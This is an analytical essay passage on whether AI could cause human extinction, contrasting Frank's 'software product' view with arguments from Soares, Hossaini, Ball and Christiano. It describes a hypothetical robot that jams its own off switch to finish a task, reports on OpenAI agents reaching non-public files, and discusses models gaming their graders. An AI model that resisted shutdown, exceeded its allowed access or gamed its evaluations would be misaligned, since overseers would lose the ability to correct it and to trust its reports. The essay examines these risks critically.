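Frank does not estimate the risk of extinction or argue that AI couldn't cause it in any of his known writings. In the Jonas essay, he attributes the belief that superintelligence could emerge at any moment to "the most breathless corners of the tech world". He groups this belief with the claim that AI agents are becoming sentient, and uses Jonas's account of life against both. He had also set aside the fear of conscious machines in the 2023 column.

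*An astrobiologist doubts AI's capacity to think* (Dawson, Mack and Williams, 2026) summarizes Frank's October 2026 radio interview in one sentence: he thinks we should regard AI as a software product, not as human. The summary doesn't mention extinction.

Anything beyond that is inference. Frank probably thinks the fear of extinction depends on machines becoming conscious, which he doesn't expect, and so doesn't share it. But he could consistently believe that a lifeless product might kill a great many people.

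Frank certainly believes that other lifeless things, such as carbon dioxide, can be dangerous without having purposes. Wisconsin Public Radio's *The new science of 'planetary intelligence'* describes him as "terrified for our future" because he thinks the climate crisis will wipe out much of humanity unless we take drastic steps.

### The argument for extinction

Greenberg (2025), in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, interviewed Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares said that building superhuman AI anytime soon, with anything like today's methods, "would be a death sentence". His reasoning goes roughly like this:

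1. Engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them. They write the training process but don't understand what it produces.
2. Training reinforces behavior that scores well, and many different drives can lead to the same behavior. A system may therefore end up with drives that nobody chose.
3. Good behavior in training doesn't reveal which drives a system has.
4. A more capable system has more options, so a small mismatch between its drives and our wishes can become a large one.
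5. A system far more capable than us would use the world's resources for its own ends. If it didn't care about us, we would die as a side effect.

Soares supports the middle steps with an analogy to evolution. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat healthily because of the foods available to them. Once people invented foods like Oreos, the same taste led them to eat unhealthily. An observer of early humans would have seen no sign of this problem, except perhaps their fondness for honeycomb.

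He also cites chatbots that have reinforced users' delusions. If you ask a chatbot whether someone with symptoms of psychosis should be told to get some sleep or told that they are the chosen one, it recommends sleep. In real conversations, chatbots have sometimes done the opposite. So a model can identify the right response when asked and still not give it in practice.

Frank would probably object to the word "drives". But in this argument a drive can be whatever a system's behavior steers towards, and none of the five steps requires the system to feel anything.

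Greenberg also objected that newer models seem to be under much better control than older ones. Soares replied that we should expect this whether the models care about the right things or merely about something that overlaps with them in training, so it isn't evidence for either view. That's logically fair, but it means years of good behavior would hardly count against his view. He relies instead on the cases where models go badly wrong, and it isn't obvious how much we can learn from a few strange failures about what a much smarter system would do.

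### The robot gets a delivery job

Frank's example of something without purposes of its own was a robot that looks for a wall plug. Suppose this robot's job is to take a parcel to the fourth floor by five o'clock. It compares plans and picks the one most likely to deliver the parcel on time. Its battery is low, and a cleaner in the main corridor switches it off on one trip in four because it gets in the way. Its options, with invented numbers, are as follows.

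| Plan | Chance that the parcel arrives on time |
|---|---|
| Leave now with a low battery | 10% |
| Recharge, then take the main corridor | 72% |
| Recharge, then take a slower route that avoids the cleaner | 90% |
| Recharge, jam the off switch, then take the main corridor | 96% |

(A charged robot that nobody interrupts succeeds 96% of the time. The cleaner stops a quarter of those trips, which leaves 72%.)

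The robot therefore finds a plug and jams its own off switch. It does both because they help with the parcel, not because anyone told it to value electricity or avoid being switched off. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called the general pattern *instrumental convergence*, meaning that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and staying in operation.

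Unlike a bacterium, the robot does nothing for its own sake. Once the parcel is on the right desk, it wouldn't resist being melted down. But if it has to deliver parcels every day, it has a reason to keep itself running for as long as the job lasts.

An obvious fix is to give the robot some credit for being switched off, but the amount is hard to get right. If the robot gets no credit, it jams the switch. If it gets as much as for a delivery, it does best by switching itself off immediately. In this example, the credit has to be exactly 96% of that for a delivery. The robot then has no preference about whether the cleaner stops it, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. It would be easier to put a delivery robot's switch out of its reach, but that's less reassuring for a system that is better than its engineers at getting around obstacles.

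The example proves that a machine can seek power and resist interruption without being alive or conscious. It needs only some ability to plan and a goal that doesn't count against jamming the switch. The example doesn't prove that real AI systems pursue goals this single-mindedly. It also falls far short of showing that a machine could cause extinction, since the cleaner can still stop the robot by tipping it over.

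Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* addresses that gap. It accepts for the sake of argument that a general superintelligence might one day exist, but argues that any path to extinction would still have checkpoints to warn us that the danger was becoming more pressing. Electricity seems to be one such checkpoint, because an AI that needed people to run the power stations would have a reason to keep those people alive, whatever its goal. This would protect us only until machines could run the power stations themselves, and any warning sign would help only if somebody noticed it.

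### The reply that AI is a product

Frank isn't known to have answered an example like this, but we can reconstruct his best reply from his claims that the robot's purpose belongs to its builders and that AI is a software product. If the purpose belongs to the builders, so does the blame. A company that sells a robot capable of jamming its own off switch has sold a defective machine, and we already have remedies for those, such as inspections before sale, recalls and compensation.

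This reply is stronger than his arguments about life because it doesn't depend on machines being stupid. It also keeps attention on the company. When people say that an AI "went rogue", it's easy to forget that somebody gave it access.

But Soares denies the first premise. When an ordinary product fails, an engineer can usually find the faulty part. Soares says that when an AI tries to escape during a test, nobody can find and change a line of code that tells it to escape. He gives the example of a ChatGPT model that flattered its users too much. OpenAI instructed it to stop, but he says this largely didn't work. If he's right, the purposes of such a system don't clearly belong to its builders, who were trying to give it different ones.

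The law could hold the builders responsible anyway. A farmer who keeps a dangerous bull may have to pay for the damage it does, even though the farmer never chose the bull's temper. But making builders pay for damage wouldn't make them able to prevent it, and after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate. Regulation would have to work in advance and cover systems that companies were still testing, since a sufficiently dangerous one could do its damage before anyone sold it. Frank's 2023 proposal would halt only public release, so it wouldn't cover that testing.

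### Danger without superintelligence

One can also accept an account of life much like Frank's and still find AI dangerous. Hossaini (2025), who works in the engineering department at King's College London, does so in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, published in the biology journal *Organisms*. He agrees that intelligence alone doesn't motivate anything and that only living things have ever shown free agency. He calls an intelligence explosion, in which smart machines design ever smarter ones, "logically possible but biologically implausible".

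Hossaini thinks the danger is that machines might acquire biological agency. He adapts a definition from the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which an autonomous agent can reproduce, helps produce its own components, and captures energy to sustain itself. The definition doesn't require intelligence. Bacteria had agency long before anything could think, and Hossaini says they kill more people than smart bombs do.

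He also gives examples of simple systems that do difficult things. Bees can solve counting tasks without any concept of number, because the way they fly past a target simplifies what they see. In 1998 researchers put a small neural network in a crude robot, which learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. Its limited sight and movement helped by simplifying the problem. Hossaini argues that if such a machine could also build its own replacements, it could spread like an invasive species and cause widespread harm without being intelligent.

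His remedies are more like an electrical code than a moral one. He wants engineering standards to limit machines' ability to seek energy directly from their surroundings, audits of energy use to look for unexpected agents, and containment plans modeled on those for epidemics. Frank's wall-plug robot, an example of a machine that is *not* an agent, already has one of the habits that Hossaini would like to regulate. (A robot that refueled itself from sunlight or vegetation would worry him more, since nobody could cut off its supply.)

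Hossaini doesn't show that any of this is close. He writes that engineers around the world are developing self-fueling systems, but names none, and he is speculating when he suggests that digital agents may already inhabit the internet. A robot that built its own replacements would also need a way to make computer chips, which are among the hardest things to manufacture.

One of Hossaini's examples weakens both his argument and Frank's. He names smallpox as an invasive species of the kind he has in mind, but earlier in the paper he explains that viruses are not alive, because they are inert outside the cells they infect. Smallpox is a virus, and it still killed hundreds of millions of people, so a catastrophe doesn't require biological agency even in the natural world. Software that copied itself from one computer to another could likewise use other people's machines and electricity, without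 a metabolism or a chip factory of its own.

### What OpenAI's agents did

The companies use the word "agents" for programs that carry out tasks on their own. Jaeger puts the word in quotation marks because he thinks programs are not proper agents and never will be. Whatever we call them, several of OpenAI's programs got into places in 2026 where they weren't supposed to be.

In June, one of OpenAI's agents reached public and non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident*, 2026). Forlini reported that OpenAI didn't know about it for months (*OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, 2026). The Australian government learned of it in September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable".

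Tech Times UK's *OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT Images* (2026) covers other incidents, including a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, four of them new. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) notes that the company rated two of the four "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

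These cases fit the view that AI is a faulty product about as well as they fit Soares's argument. They don't show that the agents had ambitions. Nineteen is a small number for a company with more than a billion weekly users, though it includes only the cases OpenAI found and chose to publish. The delays are more worrying than the damage, because Noema's checkpoints offer little protection if a company can miss a critical incident for months.

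### Christiano and Ball

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, has warned of an AI takeover. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. A takeover need not mean extinction, since people could survive without being in charge, but a permanent takeover would also be an existential catastrophe.

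The science writer Philip Ball thinks the AI industry itself has imposed the story of extinction on the rest of us. He wrote *We're all going to die, but not from AI* in October 2026, after a public panic over the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the next decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this figure was "not unreasonable".

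Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked where such claims came from. He argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that calling those creations deadly makes the men look even smarter. He thinks the real counter-argument concerns how the debate is framed rather than the probabilities.

Ball is right that skill at building a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting the end of the world. A figure like 10 percent is a personal judgment that sounds more scientific than it is. But his explanation fits some people better than others. Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the dangers, and Coxon gave up a job. Ball himself points out that Bostrom, a philosopher, was giving similar warnings in 2014, before today's chatbot companies had anything to sell. Even if the industry does profit from the story,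 that has no bearing on whether a trained system will game its grading.

Frank has more in common with Ball than with Christiano, since he and Ball both think hype has distorted the debate. Neither has a direct answer to Christiano's worry, which doesn't depend on machines being alive or on their makers being geniuses. A student can pass an exam by working out what the examiner likes, and a model can do the same with a grader. Evidence that models behave just as well when they have good reason to think nobody is checking would help to answer Christiano.
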